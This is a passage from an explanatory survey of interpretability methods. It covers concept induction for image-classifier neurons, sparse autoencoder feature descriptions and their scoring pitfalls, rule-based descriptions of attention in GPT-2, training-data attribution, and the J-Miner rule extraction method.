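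Concept induction produced 19 different labels that passed a statistical test. GPT-4, working from the same kind of object tags, produced 12, and CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to common English words, produced 5. GPT-4 gave several neurons the same label, so its 12 labels passed for 25 neurons, more than the 19 neurons for concept induction.

Later work replaced objects with measured properties such as edges and texture. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) tested 48,013 pairings of a neuron with a property, and 27.4% held on new images. The rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deep ones. These properties have exact definitions, but few users would know what an image with a high value on a texture filter looks like.

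People find the output of concept induction meaningful, though less so than descriptions written by other people. Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, showed 296 participants two sets of photographs and asked which of two lists of concepts better described the difference. Participants chose the list from concept induction over a semi-random one 87% of the time, and chose a human-written list over the one from concept induction equally often. In a second experiment, 100 people used the lists to tell apart groups of images that a classifier had got right or wrong. They did better than chance with the concept induction lists and better still with the human ones. That classifier worked from object tags instead of pixels, so the experiment didn't test whether the concepts matched anything a network had learned from raw images.

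### Features in a language model

A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, and a single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. As *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out, it learns the dictionary by minimising

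(error in reconstructing the original list)² + λ × (sum of the activations).

The second term keeps most activations at zero. Researchers call the dictionary items "features". Unlike age or income, a feature in this sense has no name until someone finds out what activates it.

The usual way to show a feature is to list the texts that activate it most. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, illustrate this with passages about a $600 Densuke watermelon, Oklahoma's state vegetable, and a person who ate 9.1 pounds of watermelon in one sitting. The alternative is a sentence such as "mentions of watermelon". With many thousands of features, researchers have a language model write these sentences and then test them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives one version of the procedure:

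1. Measure the feature's activation on each token of 50,000 short fragments of web text.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Give another model only that description, and ask it to predict the activations on ten new fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

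In a simpler version, called detection, the description is used only to predict whether each new text activates the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, which measures the description's fidelity to the feature. Checking descriptions costs more than writing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), describing 540 features cost about $5 and scoring the descriptions cost about $45.

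### When a high-scoring description is wrong

Like any measure of fidelity, the score depends on the test inputs. Suppose a feature responds only to watermelons and the description is "mentions of fruit". If half the test texts mention watermelons and the rest are random, the description scores almost perfectly, because random texts seldom mention fruit. A few texts about apples would expose the mistake. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder negative cases, in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

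Descriptions can also be too narrow. If a feature activates most strongly on watermelons and less strongly on melons and squashes, a description based on the top texts will miss most of what it does. The same 2026 paper draws its examples from every quarter of the activation range as well as from the top. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes further by scoring how well a model can use the description to sort 50 new documents by activation strength. But better sampling can't supply a concept missing from the texts. *FADE* (2025) traces gaps in some descriptions to a data set that left out concepts such as "new line".

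Tian and colleagues tested whether features respond to everything they seem to represent. They had a language model write new texts similar to a feature's top examples, then measured how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of the texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for real activating texts. The problem may be more common than this, because they had excluded about four-fifths of the features they sampled, mostly rare ones or ones that stopped responding when their texts were shortened.

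One known cause of exceptions is that a specific feature can respond in place of a general one. For example, a "maths" feature may not respond to algebra because a separate "algebra" feature does. The description "responds to maths" then has an exception that none of the top examples would show.

In preliminary tests in the same study, adding a written description to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers attribute this to vague and overly general descriptions.

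A description can also be accurate but fit many features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) estimates that the average description supplies only 70% of the information needed to identify its feature. Picking out one feature among 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no answers, so a description that supplied seven of them would leave about eight candidates. McCann proves that detection scores can't reveal this problem, because they test each description only against its own feature.

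Comparing features side by side can reveal arbitrary divisions between them. In *DECODE* (2026), a participant examined one feature that responded to "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that responded only to "state". The written descriptions were faithful, but together they showed that the autoencoder had divided words beginning with "sta" arbitrarily. Participants made little use of the interpretability scores.

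Descriptions of model features have scored moderately in recent tests. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes features in models that control robots. When video clips were ranked using these descriptions, a clip that activated the feature came above one that didn't 76% of the time on average across 12 feature-task pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Shuffling the descriptions among the features lowered the average by 17 percentage points. One description did worse than guessing, at 42%. The researchers sensibly treat each description as a hypothesis.

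*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes features without using examples. It inserts a feature's direction (its entry in the dictionary) into a language model trained to put such directions into words. With the best configuration, the resulting descriptions agreed with existing ones for 52% and 56% of features on two general test sets. In a late layer of the same model, agreement was about 25%. Since the existing descriptions came from top-activating texts, a disagreement doesn't show which description is wrong.

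### Writing a feature as a set of rules

A sentence such as "mentions of watermelon" still leaves a reader to decide what counts. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extract explicit rules from the weights of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They study attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. In simplified form, a feature's activation is

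max(0, Σ aᵢvᵢ), with aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ),

where vᵢ is how much earlier token i promotes the feature and sᵢ is how strongly it attracts attention. The attention weights aᵢ always add up to 1, so tokens compete for attention.

This gives three kinds of rule. A skip-gram rule promotes a feature when one pattern follows another, as in "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". An absence rule suppresses a feature, as "Montreal … speaks" does for English. A counting rule depends on how often something appears.

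One feature responds to web addresses, following the rule "[://] … [com]", unless "twitter" also appears. An example with invented numbers shows how "twitter" can stop the response. Suppose "://" has v = 1 and s = 2. If it is the only relevant token, it gets all the attention and the activation is 1. If "twitter" is added, with v = −0.5 and s = 3, it gets 73% of the attention and "://" gets 27%. The weighted sum is then 0.27 − 0.37 = −0.10, so the activation falls to zero.

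The top-activating texts can't show this rule, because texts containing "twitter" are never among them. A user would see a list of web addresses and conclude that the feature responds to all web addresses. A counterfactual would reveal the exception, but only if the user thought to add "twitter". Friedman and colleagues systematically inserted suppressing words into texts that activated first-layer features, and activation fell further with each added copy.

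The paper gives different figures for how common such suppression is, from over a quarter of features in the first layer to a majority of those with skip-gram rules. Most features needed around 100 skip-gram rules for a good description, which is more than anyone could keep in mind. The rules fitted later layers less well. The tests used only the strongest activations and zeros, so they don't show whether the rules predict weaker ones.

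### Tracing one answer or stating a tendency

The choice between examples and descriptions also arises for a language model's answers. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty. A developer could look for training documents that led to the answer, either by searching for matching text or by estimating how the answer's probability would change if the model had been trained without a given document. The second method extends the idea of an influential training case to text. The developer can easily read and fix a document that contains the wrong year, but finding it doesn't prove that it caused the answer, since hundreds of other documents might have had the same effect.

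The developer could instead state a tendency, such as "the model gives the year of signature when asked for the year of ratification". If true, this statement covers questions nobody has asked yet. To test it, the developer has to ask the model about other treaties, because the document with the wrong year can't show whether the tendency is real.

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) produces general statements of this kind for language models trained to classify texts, for example as spam or toxic. The method translates a model's internal states into words from its vocabulary and records whether each word appears in the translation. It then fits a short rule to these yes-or-no variables. Across six tasks with two classes, a rule with one variable agreed with the model on 76.7% of texts, and a rule with 16 variables agreed on 88.8%. Always giving the more common answer would have matched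 the model on 50% to 57% of texts.

The rules are less reliable on texts that the model classified wrongly, where an auditor would most want them. On 281 such texts, they matched the model's answer only 66.2% of the time. The names of the variables can also mislead. For one negative review, the variables "worse" and "amazing" were both on, although neither word appeared in the text. Gao and colleagues warn that the names label internal events and don't have their ordinary meanings.

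### What depends on tables and linear conditions

Examples and descriptions keep their main strengths and weaknesses outside tables, but the exact reasoning that REASONX performs is much harder to transfer. One of J-Miner's two types of rule is a linear scorecard, so a solver could work with it. Suppose a scorecard classifies a review as negative if

−1 + 2·bad + worse − 2·amazing > 0,

where each variable is 1 if on and 0 if off. A review with "bad" and "worse" on and "amazing" off scores 2. A solver could prove that turning "worse" off isn't enough to change the answer, while turning "bad" off is. But the user can't turn off a variable. They can only edit the review, and deleting the word "bad" may leave the variable on. In the lender's table, by contrast, savings of 3 is something an applicant can enter directly. Gao and colleagues found that deletions chosen with the help of their rules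 shifted the model's score in the predicted direction more often than random deletions did, which is useful but far from a guarantee.

For the same reason, a proof that no solution exists would show only that no setting of the variables changes the scorecard's answer. Some rewording might still change the model's answer.

Even straight-line conditions on the internal numbers may be the wrong way to describe some concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that some concepts lie on curved surfaces and that each feature covers only part of a surface. If a model arranged the months in a circle, one feature might respond to late spring and another to early summer. Someone who examined either feature alone could invent a meaning for it, but would have to see the whole group to recognise the calendar.

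Background knowledge transfers more easily when it concerns categories. The rule for the cough classifier relied on the statement that a dry cough is a lung finding, which needed only labelled recordings. The constraint "age cannot fall" needs a variable for age, which a photograph of a face doesn't include. A second model could estimate age, but the constraint would then be only as reliable as that estimate.
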